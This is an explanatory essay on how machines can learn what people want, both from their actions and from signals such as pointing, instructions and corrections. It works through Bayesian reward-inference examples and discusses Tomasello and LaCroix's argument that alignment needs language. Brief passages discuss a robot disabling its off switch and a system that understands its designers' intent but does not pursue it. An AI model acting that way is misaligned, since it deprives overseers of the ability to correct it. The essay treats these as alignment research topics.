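# Learning What People Want from Their Actions and from Their Signals

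## Two kinds of evidence about what a person wants

In value learning, a machine learns what people want from evidence instead of being given a goal in advance. One broad kind of evidence is people's actions, from which an onlooker can often work out what they were trying to do. The other is the signals people use to tell each other what they want, in words, corrections and gestures. Computer scientists began with actions, and psychologists who study apes and infants have asked whether a creature that is good at reading actions must also be good at reading signals.

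A woman in her kitchen wants a jar of honey from the top shelf. She stretches up on her toes, but her fingers stop a hand's breadth short. A helper in the doorway sees this and gets the jar down. In a second version of the scene, she has noticed him. She stays flat on her feet, looks at him, looks at the shelf and points, and he gets the jar down. Her arm had much the same shape and he did the same thing both times, but he had to make different assumptions to work out what she wanted.

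To infer what the woman wants from her reach, the helper has to assume that she does roughly what will get her what she wants. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) bases its account of how people read one another on the premise that agents tend to act rationally toward their goals within the limits their surroundings set. The helper also needs some idea of what she believes. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), a shopper named Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can holds it. If the onlooker already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the better explanation. The helper does not need to think about himself to interpret the reach, which would make just as much sense if the woman were alone in the house.

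Pointing makes sense only when someone else is there to see it. If a woman points at a jar, the gesture doesn't bring it any closer, so a helper who considers only its physical effect will see no purpose in it. He has to recognize that she is pointing for him. He also has to know what they are doing together, because a pointing finger by itself is very vague. Tomasello (2006), in *Why Don't Apes Point?*, imagines someone who meets you in the street and points at the side of a building. The sensible reply is "Huh?" But if you both know that you are looking for your new dentist's office, you understand the gesture at once.

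### Goals, communicative intentions and two kinds of pointing

An act's goal is the state of affairs that the person is trying to bring about, such as honey on the counter. A communicative intention is the signaller's further intention that the receiver recognise that someone is telling him something. It can fail even when the goal succeeds. Tomasello describes an experiment by Schwe and Markman in which an adult responded to two-year-olds' requests in various ways. In one, the adult misunderstood which object the child wanted, refused to give her the wrong one, and then handed over the right one as a supposed substitute. Although the child now had the object she wanted, she was still not fully satisfied and often asked again. Apparently she had wanted the adult to understand her as well as to hand over the object.

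It is possible to understand a person's goals without understanding what they are trying to communicate. Apes, for instance, have used a person's failed reach to find hidden food when pointing did not help them.

Pointing can also be imperative or informative. An imperative point is a request ("give me that"), so it is evidence of what the pointer wants for herself. An informative point tells the other person something useful to him ("it is there"). It is evidence of where something is, and it shows mainly that the pointer would like to help. Suppose the helper has been searching the kitchen for honey to put in his own tea, and the woman, who dislikes honey, points at the shelf. She makes the same gesture as before, but if he takes it as a request, he will bring honey to someone who does not want it.

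Infants seem to point informatively very early. Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2006), in *12- and 18-Month-Olds Point to Provide Information for Others*, set out to show that infants point to tell a person where to find what she is looking for. In one set-up that Tomasello describes, an adult stapled papers without trying to involve the child. While the adult was distracted, the stapler was moved. When the adult came back, picked up the papers and looked around with palms raised, 12-month-olds quite often pointed to the stapler, and not to another object that had moved at the same time. The infants had no evident use for a stapler themselves.

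Psychologists also recognise declarative pointing, in which a child points to share interest in a thing ("Look!") rather than to ask for it. In another experiment with 12-month-olds, adults varied how they responded to such points. Infants kept trying when the adult only looked at the object, only showed excitement, or did not react. They were content when the adult looked back and forth between the object and the child and said something appreciative.

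Researchers disagree about how much a one-year-old means by pointing. Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007), in *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, hold that a 12-month-old who points for an adult is in some sense trying to influence the adult's mental states. Southgate, Van Maanen and Csibra, in *Infant pointing*, accept that the gesture is communicative but doubt that this is the motive. They argue that the infant is asking a question. Not every imperative point ("give me that") involves a communicative intention. Tomasello allows that a creature might point this way only because the movement has brought food before, and he suspects that apes who point for their keepers may be doing this.

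### The vocabulary of value learning

Observed behaviour here means actions that a person takes to get something done, not to tell the observer anything. The reach is an example. An explicit signal is an act meant to tell someone something, such as an instruction, a correction or a pointing gesture. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) similarly distinguishes information that people purposefully communicate from information that they leak. Someone who lines up shoes neatly by the door leaks information. They don't mean it as a message, but they took the trouble to do it, so a robot could conclude that it should leave the shoes tidy.

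Whether a movement is ordinary behaviour or a signal depends on what the person intends, so the same movement can be either. Someone who shoves a robot out of her way may only want to get past, or she may also be teaching it to keep its distance. A cook who makes dinner slowly so that an apprentice can follow is doing something closer to signalling than a cook who is just making dinner.

To learn from either kind of evidence, a machine needs a way to represent what the person wants. This is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome or course of action a number for how good it is for the person. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and finds good actions, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed actions and looks for the reward function that would explain them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell,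 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and noted that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) leaves "optimal" out of its definition, which suits human behaviour better because people make mistakes, forget things and change their minds.

### From an action to a goal, in numbers

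The standard way to allow for fumbling is the noisy-rational choice model, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality. It is the assumption that people pick better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Written out, the probability that a person with reward function r picks action a is

P(a | r) = exp(β × r(a)) / Σ exp(β × r(a′))

where the sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ open to her, including a itself. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she takes only the best action.

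This gives the chance of an action for a known reward function. The observer has the opposite problem: he knows the action and wants the reward function. Bayes' rule turns the one into the other:

P(r | a) = P(a | r) × P(r) / P(a)

His belief in a reward function after seeing the action is proportional to his belief beforehand, P(r), times the likelihood of the action under that reward function. Dividing by P(a), the overall chance of the action across all candidates, makes the beliefs add to 1.

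Put the honey on the left of the shelf and a tin of tea on the right. The helper thinks it equally likely that the woman wants either, so each goal starts at 0.50. She can reach left or reach right. A reach toward the thing she wants is worth 1, a reach toward the other thing is worth 0, and β is 2. If she wants honey, the likelihood that she reaches left is

exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

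and if she wants tea it is 1 / 8.39, or 0.12. She reaches left. Belief in honey becomes (0.88 × 0.50) / (0.88 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.50), which is 0.88. The posterior equals the likelihood here only because the goals started at even odds and the two likelihoods mirror each other. Had the helper begun at 0.10 for honey, say because she usually avoids sugar, the same reach would have brought him up to just 0.45.

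With even odds restored, the value of β decides how much a reach can teach:

| β | Belief in honey after one reach to the left | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.88 | above 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column treats each reach as a separate choice. In the bottom row, the woman reaches left or right regardless of what she wants, so the helper can't learn what she wants, however many reaches it observes.

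The observer needs a value for β, and a wrong guess does harm. Suppose her true β is 0.5. She will reach the wrong way about 38 times in 100, and a helper who assumes β = 5 will be 99 percent sure of the wrong goal after seeing one such mistake. A helper who assumes too low a β only stays unsure for longer. This fits with the experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which paired simulated demonstrators, from random movers to experts, with learners that assumed different values of β, and in which guessing slightly too low appeared to be better than guessing too high. The paper also notes that most current Bayesian methods of inverse reinforcement learning still need their designers to supply β.

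β can't be estimated from the person's choices alone, because β and the reward enter the formula only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning some case in which the rewards are already known. The survey covers systems that learn from people's judgements, often a choice between two options, which are usually modelled by the same formula with β set to 1.

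One number may not capture all the ways people go wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a noisy-rational model with a learned β could approximate many known systematic biases and improved reward inference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the model is useful but calls for richer ones. It also notes that marketing researchers widely use a rival model, in which people always choose the option they value most but random disturbances shift those values. The noisy-rational formula seems reasonable as a first approximation, but it is a poor model of someone who makes the same mistake every time, because it treats errors as random scatter around the best choice.

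The helper can apply the same calculation when she points. If he values an act only by how much it physically brings the honey or the tea closer, pointing left and pointing right are both worth 0, whichever she wants. Each then has a likelihood of 0.50 under either goal, so his belief stays at 0.50 and he learns nothing, even though pointing is the clearest evidence she could give him. If he instead takes her pointing as a request and counts what he will do in response, pointing left is worth 1 if she wants honey, because he will fetch it. His belief then rises to 0.88, as it did for the reach. The formula is the same, but he has changed what he takes her to be choosing between, which required him to treat her gesture as meant for him.

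### Why machines need both

Engineers want systems to learn what people want because they cannot simply write it down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives the example of a very capable system told to cure cancer. As stated, that goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Adding prohibitions one at a time does not help much, because the system then looks for the nearest route that nobody thought to forbid. Soares adds that a system could work out what its engineers intended and still not act on it, so they must also design it to pursue what it learns.

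A machine that learns only by watching people may miss what they tell it. Suppose a household robot has seen a woman take honey every morning for a year, and one day she tells it that her doctor has ruled out sugar. If the robot doesn't treat her statement as evidence about what she wants, it will set out the honey again the next day, because that is what a year of observations supports.

A machine that only obeys instructions may miss what people meant. Jeon and colleagues consider a robot that has to travel somewhere and is told, "Do not go into the water". Standing still would satisfy the instruction, but a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. To work that out, the robot has to ask why she chose those words over others, which is much like asking why a woman would stretch toward the left end of a shelf.

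Views differ on how similar reading a person's signals is to reading their goals from their actions. On one view, which Jeon and colleagues develop most fully, a signal is one more kind of behaviour, and a system can learn from it with the same choice model once it knows what the person was choosing between. Tomasello holds that reading a signal takes a separate ability to grasp communicative intentions, which a creature can lack even if it reads goals well. A third view holds that assuming cooperation turns the ability to read goals into the ability to read signals. It builds on the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which a human and a robot both score by the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function at the start.

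## The view that a signal is one more kind of behaviour

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed three principles for AI systems in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates them in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first is that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. The second is that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are. The third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour".

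The third principle does not mention speech. But *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a second-hand summary of talks he gave two years later, reports that he wants machines to use what people say together with their general behaviour and written records, since some speakers are mistaken or mean harm. Speaking is something people do, so if a woman says "honey, please", her words are evidence of what she wants. They are usually very good evidence, but they do not settle the matter by themselves.

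In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell worries that people act so far from rationally that it may be very hard for a machine to reconstruct their preferences from their behaviour. He adds that these preferences change, sometimes with mood. Both worries apply to speech as much as to reaching, so neither is a reason to treat the two differently.

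### Options and what they stand for

Jeon and colleagues worked out how a machine could apply this idea to almost any kind of feedback. Its designers have to specify two things. The choice set contains everything the person could have done instead, whether or not anyone showed her a list. The grounding function is the rule that says which of the robot's courses of action each option stands for. The robot needs this rule because a reward function scores courses of action, and it can't score a sentence or the press of a button. With the grounding function written as ψ, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is

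P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option stands for several courses of action, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)). This is the noisy-rational choice model again, with ψ added.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using this formula. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best one by a certain amount on average, because she settles for what is good enough. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the noisy-rational formula gives the one that adds the fewest assumptions (the one with maximum entropy). A larger shortfall means a smaller β. The formula is therefore a sensible default for someone whose habits we don't know, but this argument is not evidence that people actually choose this way.

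Here is a small example, loosely based on their own illustration of a robot finding its way around a rug. A household robot is bringing a woman her tea, and a pale rug lies in between. It can go straight across, go around, or stay where it is. It considers two reward functions equally likely:

| | Across the rug | Around the rug | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| She minds the rug | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| She does not mind | 2 | 1 | 0 |

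In a demonstration, she carries the tea herself while the robot watches. Her choice set is every route she could have taken, and the grounding function maps each route to itself. In a comparison, the robot shows her two routes and she picks one. The grounding function still maps each route to itself, but the choice set contains only those two routes.

Pressing the off switch is also a choice, though the options are less obvious. Suppose the robot is heading for the rug and she switches it off just before it gets there. She could have done nothing and let the robot complete its route. Instead she chose the route so far, followed by standing still. The robot can treat the press as a comparison between those two courses and use what it learns the next time it comes to a rug.

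For language, the choice set is the instructions she might have given, such as "keep off the rug", "stay where you are" and "go straight across" in this example. Each instruction stands for all the courses of action consistent with it, which are assumed to be equally likely. "Keep off the rug" covers going around and staying put, so its average value is 1.5 if she minds the rug and 0.5 if she doesn't.

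Reward and punishment look simplest of all, since a designer could just record +1 for praise and −1 for a scolding. But studies that Jeon and colleagues cite found that people praise or scold according to how the robot did relative to what they expected. So in their model, praise stands for what the robot did and a scolding stands for what the person expected it to do. The probability of praise is

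P(+1 | r) = exp(β × r(done)) / (exp(β × r(done)) + exp(β × r(expected)))

and the probability of a scolding is 1 minus this. Take β = 1 and a woman who doesn't mind the rug. The robot goes around it, which is worth 1 to her. If she expected it to stay put, worth 0, the chance that she praises it is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)), or 0.73. If she expected it to come straight across, worth 2, the chance is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(2)), or 0.27. She has the same tastes and the robot took the same route, yet she will probably praise it in one case and scold it in the other. A robot that took praise as a plain score would conclude that its route had got worse, when only her expectations had gone up.

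The robot can run the calculation backwards too. Suppose it crosses the rug when she expected it to go around, and she scolds it. The chance of a scolding is 0.88 if she minds the rug and 0.27 if she doesn't, so its belief that she minds rises from 0.50 to 0.77. All five kinds of feedback can go through the same steps:

| What she does | Likelihood if she minds | Likelihood if she does not | Belief that she minds |
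|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the tea around the rug | exp(2) / (exp(0) + exp(2) + exp(1)) = 0.67 | exp(1) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Picks "around" over "across" | exp(2) / (exp(0) + exp(2)) = 0.88 | exp(1) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Scolds the robot for crossing | exp(2) / (exp(0) + exp(2)) = 0.88 | exp(1) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Switches it off before the rug | exp(1) / (exp(0) + exp(1)) = 0.73 | exp(0) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.12 | 0.86 |
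| Says "keep off the rug" | exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.55 | exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(0) + exp(2)) = 0.16 | 0.77 |

The robot learns most when the woman switches it off, because she would be unlikely to give up her tea to protect a rug she didn't care about. It learns least from the demonstration, but only because it is choosing between two reward functions. In the illustration by Jeon and colleagues, which has more possible reward functions, a demonstration ruled out more of them than a comparison did. The demonstration also showed that the person wanted to reach the goal, which the comparison couldn't show because both of its routes ended there.

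### What a common scale makes possible

Because each kind of feedback gives a likelihood, the robot can combine them by multiplying the likelihoods. If she carries her tea around the rug one day and switches the robot off before it reaches the rug the next day, its belief that she minds reaches 0.94. Multiplying assumes that the two acts are independent once we know what she wants.

Jeon and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence to learn how a simulated robot arm should balance efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate ways of weighting the three. First, a designer wrote a reward function that worked well in two practice settings. They treated even this as evidence, which showed that the designer liked how the arm moved in those settings but left open how it should move elsewhere. Some of the candidates that fitted this evidence took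 the arm too close to the person or the table in two new settings. The designer then improved one of the arm's movements and chose between two others. Every candidate that survived all three steps produced the right movement in all four settings.

The common scale can also help a robot decide which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues had a program request whichever kind would narrow down the candidates most. Demonstrations were better early on, when the program knew little, and comparisons were better later for settling the details.

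A robot that treats a person's interventions as information also has a reason not to disable its off switch. Quanta describes a game in which a robot, Robbie, may book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie thinks the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of 10, so that is the expected value of booking without asking. Doing nothing is worth 0, so if Robbie lets her veto the booking, every outcome below zero becomes zero. If all values in the range are equally likely, the room has a positive value six times in ten and is then worth 30 on average, so letting her decide is worth 18. This relies on Harriet knowing what she wants, because if she vetoed at random, asking her would be worth only 5.

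### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on six kinds of feedback. A rating was a score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour, and a comparison was a choice of the better of two stretches. A demonstration was an example of expert behaviour, and a correction was a better version of something the learner had done. A description was a score for a type of situation and action, in effect "moves like these are good", and a descriptive preference was a ranking of two such types.

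Metz and colleagues used ten simulated tasks. In six, a jointed body, such as a two-legged walker or a swimmer, had to learn to move. One was a robot-arm task, and three were driving tasks (merging, a highway and a roundabout). A program, rather than people, generated the feedback from each task's true reward function or, for demonstrations and corrections, from expert agents that were already trained. For each kind of feedback, Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on about 10,000 items. They then trained new agents with each reward model and scored them by the true reward.

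All six kinds of feedback worked to some degree. In three tasks, agents that learned from some kinds matched the experts. In others, including the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best on the swimmer. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for training AI systems on human judgements. But comparisons worked relatively well when there was little feedback.

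Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the feedback. The reward models built on ratings and comparisons drifted furthest from the true reward, while those built on descriptions drifted least. Agents often performed surprisingly well even when their reward models were much less accurate. Moderate noise sometimes improved performance, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mostly obscures the differences between nearly equal pairs, so the model relies more on clear differences.

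Combining all six types of feedback had mixed results. Agents trained on the average of the six models did as well as the best single type on one running task, but no better than average on the two-legged walker. In a smaller preliminary trial, every pair of types that left out corrections did better than either type alone. These results don't directly test the multiplication rule, because Metz and colleagues averaged the outputs of separately trained models, whereas Jeon and colleagues would multiply the likelihoods and learn one reward function from all the feedback.

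The study supports the claim that very different kinds of feedback can all be used to learn a reward function. It is weaker evidence that a machine would learn what a person wants. Metz and colleagues could predict little about how well an agent would do from how closely its learned reward function matched the true one. On the task with a humanoid body, agents came close to expert performance even though their reward models matched the true reward rather poorly. Such a model is good enough for walking, but a household robot with a wrong reward function might do well in the situations it trained on and badly in new ones.

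The success of descriptions also calls for some caution. Each description was the average true reward of a cluster of similar moments, attached to a typical example from that cluster. A person would have to put the same information into words, and the machine would have to work out which moments the words referred to. The simulation skipped both steps, as Metz and colleagues partly recognise when they note that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

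### Where the meaning comes from

The skipped step is the grounding function, and how much a machine must already know to have one varies a great deal. It needs to know almost nothing for a demonstration or a comparison, and only what the switch does for the off switch. When someone pushes a robot's arm, the push moves the arm, but a designer still has to decide how far to bend the rest of the movement to match. Jeon and colleagues use the smooth path closest to the original. Reward and punishment are harder because the robot can't see what the person expected. With an instruction such as "keep off the rug", the sound alone doesn't favour any route. The robot has to be told, or find out, that the words rule out crossing the rug, which is the meaning it was supposed to learn from her.

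Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this. They list the grounding of language as a key difficulty, and they took the word "grounding" from research on that problem. Their formula helps once the literal meaning is known, as it did for the robot that was told not to go into the water. The calculation is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners get from what a sentence literally means to what the speaker meant by it. So the view explains this part of how people understand language, but it takes the literal meaning as given.

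The problem is plainer with a pointing finger, which has very little literal meaning. When the woman pointed left, toward the honey, the helper's belief in honey rose to 0.88 only because he read the gesture as "that one". If he reads it as "not that one" and so would fetch the other thing, the same point lowers his belief to 0.12. If he thinks the two readings equally likely, his belief stays at 0.50. The formula doesn't determine which reading is right, but he doesn't need to be certain. If he is 90 percent confident in "that one", his belief still rises to 0.80.

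Someone who holds the view can reply that a machine could learn the grounding function from data, as it learns other things. Jeon and colleagues cite earlier work on grounding language, including a system that used inverse reinforcement learning to follow instructions. In the honey example, suppose the helper knows how to read a reach but has no idea whether a point means "that one" or "not that one". One morning the woman reaches left, falls short, and then points left. The reach raises his belief that she wants honey to 0.88, and because the point agrees with it, his belief that a point means "that one" rises from 0.50 to 0.79. If her reach and her point agree on two more mornings, and she makes a new choice each time, that belief rises to 0.98. He has learned what pointing means from behaviour alone, using the same rule throughout.

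This is a good reply, I think it is fair to say, for signals with a fairly stable meaning.

But it depends on data that pairs each signal with separate evidence of what the person wanted, such as what she did next, or whether she accepted or corrected the response. Recordings of many people pointing, or a large set of instructions alone, would not be enough. If the helper is unsure both what she wants and what pointing means, "she wants honey and means that one" and "she wants tea and means not that one" fit her gesture equally well. Annotators could instead mark which courses of action satisfy each instruction, but then people who already understand the instructions are supplying the meaning.

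The data also have to include the situation. Pointing at the side of a building made sense only to people who were looking for the dentist's office together. A fixed table matching gestures to courses of action could not cover this, so the grounding function has to take into account what both people know and are trying to do. The formula allows this, but the more of the shared situation a designer puts into the grounding function, the more of the interpretation happens there and the less the choice model explains.

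A machine must also recognise which acts are signals. Jeon and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they considered a person who can choose between kinds of feedback. In a simulated world with lava, a person could either switch a robot off or correct its path. If she switched it off when she could have corrected it, a robot that took the unused option into account became more confident that lava was bad, because every available correction led through lava. Robots that reasoned this way learned more, provided the simulated person chose her kind of feedback carefully. When she chose it at random, the same reasoning led the robot to badly wrong conclusions, and Jeon and colleagues advise against assuming careful choice for people who choose poorly.

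They add in a footnote that people adapt their behaviour to what the robot can interpret only when they are deliberately communicating with it. So the robot has to know, or guess, whether an act was meant for it before it can settle on the right choice set. It could treat "she is telling me something" as another hypothesis and weigh it by the same rule as the rest, but its designers would first have to give it that hypothesis or a way to arrive at it.

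## The view that reading signals takes an ability of its own

To learn from a gesture, a robot has to recognise that someone made it for the robot to see, and then work out what it stands for. The choice model takes both as given. Tomasello, a psychologist who compares apes with human infants, thinks they require an ability that a creature can lack even if it is good at recognising others' goals.

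In 1999 Tomasello held that only humans understand others as agents with goals and perceptions, and that joint attention followed more or less automatically from that understanding. By 2006 new experiments had convinced him that at least some great apes understand goals and perceptions too. Chimpanzees follow another's gaze around barriers, and they act differently depending on whether a competitor can see a piece of food. They also gesture to one another, using visual gestures only when the other is already looking. Captive chimpanzees will hold out an arm toward food so that a person hands it over. Yet Tomasello knew of no reliable observation of one ape pointing for another, only a single unrepeated report about wild bonobos. If apes can gesture and know what others see, their failure to point for one another must come from lacking something else.

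### What a pointing gesture asks of its reader

Suppose an adult hides a toy in one of three buckets. A child is searching for it, and a helper who knows where it is points to the middle bucket. The helper has no use for the toy and only wants the child to know where it is.

Tomasello calls this an embedded intention, because it is an intention about someone else's state of mind. The child can understand a reach by inferring only "he wants what is in the bucket", but to understand the point she has to infer "he wants me to know that the toy is in the bucket".

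She also needs what Tomasello calls common ground, the kind of shared understanding that gave the pointing at the dentist's building its meaning. In the hiding game, both of them know that she is searching and that he is helping. Tomasello thinks chimpanzees have neither the embedded intention nor the common ground. In his view, they treat the game as a problem to solve alone, and the finger as one more possible clue in the room.

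He gives three further reasons why apes do not point. They lack the motives to share experiences and to help others by informing them. They can't tell what is new to someone else. They do not learn gestures by imitation, as devices that either party can use. He proposes that all five reasons arise because only humans have what he calls shared intentionality, meaning that they form joint goals in which each party has a role and is ready to help the other with theirs.

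This proposal leaves it unclear whether the apes lack a cognitive skill or an assumption about others. The ability to think about another's thoughts might be hard to build into a machine, while an engineer might simply write in the expectation that others will be helpful. Tomasello says that shared intentionality involves a new motivation and "perhaps" new forms of mental representation, so he does not decide between the two. If the expectation of help is enough, his evidence fits the view that cooperation turns goal reading into signal reading at least as well as it fits his own.

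Some signals work without a separate ability to read them. A young chimpanzee who wants to climb onto its mother's back may start by pulling her rear end down. The mother learns to respond at the first touch, and soon the infant just touches her and waits. The touch has become a signal, although neither animal has to think about being told anything. Tomasello suspects that some human infants first learn to point this way. He cites studies by Franco and Butterworth in which many young infants pointed for others without yet understanding when others pointed for them. A separate ability is therefore most plausible for signals whose meaning changes with the situation, since experience alone can teach a fixed response to a fixed signal.

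### One finger, many meanings

The meaning of pointing varies more than that of almost any other signal. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone trying to teach the word "two" by pointing at two nuts. The learner may well think that "two" is the name of that particular group of nuts. Wittgenstein also asks the reader to point at a piece of paper, then at its shape, its colour and its number, and the hand does much the same thing each time.

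The same goes for the woman's honey. If she points at the jar, she may mean the jar, the honey, the amber colour, the fact that only one jar is left, or the crack in its lid. Aiming more carefully can't show which she means, because all of these are in the same place. She could add a word, such as "colour", but that helps only someone who already knows the word.

People narrow a signal's meaning by using what they know about each other. Tomasello describes an experiment he ran with Haberl, in which an adult exclaimed over something, asked for it and gestured vaguely toward three objects. The child had played with all three, but the adult had played with only two. Infants of 12 and 18 months gave him the one that was new to him. In a similar study by Moll and colleagues, an adult looked at an object she and the child had just finished playing with and said excitedly that it was cool. Infants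 of 14 and 18 months assumed she meant something else and looked around for it.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson explained how a listener might do this in *Relevance* (1986). In their account, a person has an informative intention if she wants to make something apparent to someone. She has a communicative intention if she also wants it to be apparent to both of them that she has this intention. A woman who leaves the empty honey jar on the counter, hoping her husband will notice it and think she forgot to put it away, has only the informative intention. If she holds the jar up in front of him and raises her eyebrows, she has both.

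The openness matters because a person who openly asks for someone's attention implies that she has something worth attending to. Sperber and Wilson call an interpretation more relevant the more it changes what the listener can conclude and the less effort it takes to reach. The listener can therefore try interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that is worth the effort. Suppose the husband is writing a shopping list when his wife points at a nearly empty jar of honey. He already knows the jar is there, and its colour doesn't matter for the list, so he takes her to mean that the honey is running out and writes "honey". If they had been choosing paint for the kitchen, he would have thought of the colour first.

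This account supports Tomasello in one respect. The husband can expect her gesture to be worth his while only after he has recognised it as a gesture to him. If he had only noticed that her arm was near the shelf, he would have no reason to suppose that its position meant anything useful. But Sperber and Wilson do not give a way to measure effort or the value of a conclusion, so calling the right interpretation the most relevant one after the fact is much easier than building a machine that would have picked it beforehand.

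### LaCroix's argument that alignment needs language

Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, makes a much stronger claim, this one about machines. He argued in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. Value alignment means that an AI system's objectives match people's values. He published a revised version of the argument as *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024).

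LaCroix takes from Tomasello's later books the idea that people with a lot of common ground can commit to a joint task without complex language. As they come to share less, they need more words and grammar. LaCroix expects a very capable AI system to share very little common ground with us.

His main argument comes from economics. A principal-agent problem can arise whenever one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act for her. Say a woman pays a neighbour to look after her beehives. He may know that he is bad at beekeeping, while she does not (hidden knowledge). He may skip inspections when she can't see him (hidden action). Or they may both know that he neglected the hives, but he can safely deny it because no court could check.

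LaCroix relies on a result from a textbook by Laffont and Martimort. If the agent has no private information, the principal can offer him a contract that makes him do exactly what she would have done, even if his aims conflict with hers. So conflicting aims are not enough to cause the problem, and LaCroix argues that they aren't necessary either. In a game where the principal picks a number and both players win if the agent guesses it, they want the same thing but will still usually lose.

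With its intermediate conclusions written out, the argument has seven steps:

1. Aligning an AI system with people is a principal-agent problem, with people as the principal and the system as the agent.
2. Principal-agent problems come from gaps in information rather than from conflicting aims as such.
3. So the alignment problem is mainly a problem of gaps in information.
4. Closing these gaps takes some means of passing information between the parties.
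5. The more complex the gap, the richer this means has to be.
6. Language is uniquely rich and flexible, because people can combine words into phrases, and phrases into longer ones, to be as specific as they like.
7. So complex alignment problems can't be solved without language.

His second argument is an analogy with early AI systems, which followed hand-written rules and failed because nobody could write a rule for every contingency. Modern systems learn their own rules, but people still fix the systems' objective functions in advance. LaCroix expects fixed objectives to be brittle in the same way, particularly since people's values change.

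Inverse reinforcement learning is an exception, because the system learns its objective from behaviour. LaCroix replies that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, that the method falsely assumes people act optimally, and that asking someone what she wants is much faster than watching her. His objection about optimality applies to the earliest versions of the method, but not to those that use the noisy-rational choice model. His point about speed is stronger, since in a high-stakes case there may be no time to collect enough examples.

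### Whether alignment is mainly a lack of information

The contract result depends on the agent wanting something that the principal can withhold. Suppose the neighbour would inspect the hives for any payment above 3, and the inspection is worth 10 to the woman. If she can see whether he inspects them, she can pay him 4 when he does and nothing when he doesn't. He is then 1 better off doing the work, even if he dislikes bees. If she can't see, he can stay at home, say that he went and collect the 4.

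If the neighbour were replaced by a robot whose reward function counted only how quickly it got around the hives, the robot would still rush. It would do so even if the woman could watch everything it did and it had a complete and accurate record of what she wanted, because she has nothing to offer it. This is Soares's worry that a system could work out what its engineers intended and not act on it. LaCroix notes in passing that the contract result is provable only within an economic model, which may not fit real interactions.

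A defender could say that changing the reward function is equivalent to a contract, and that engineers with full information about the robot would spot the fault and correct it. That reply is reasonable, but it concerns what people don't know about the machine, while value learning concerns what the machine doesn't know about people. Hidden knowledge and hidden action are also things that the agent knows and the principal doesn't, so the economics in step 2 mostly concerns gaps that the woman could not close by telling the robot what she wants. The number-guessing game is the only example where the principal knows something that the agent doesn't.

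Nyrup (2026), reviewing Travis LaCroix's *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, the book that develops the economic comparison, raises a related doubt about whether the comparison goes very deep. Nyrup's reason is that a human agent usually knows his own skills and conduct better than his employer does, whereas an AI system may have no access to information about its own behaviour, or may not be able to use it as a person would.

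The woman and her neighbour already speak the same language. He can tell her that he inspected the hives, but she has no reason to believe him. Economists address this problem by designing contracts that give him an incentive to reveal what he knows. LaCroix could fairly reply that he only called language necessary, not sufficient. Even so, the standard examples do not show that the parties' problem was a lack of language.

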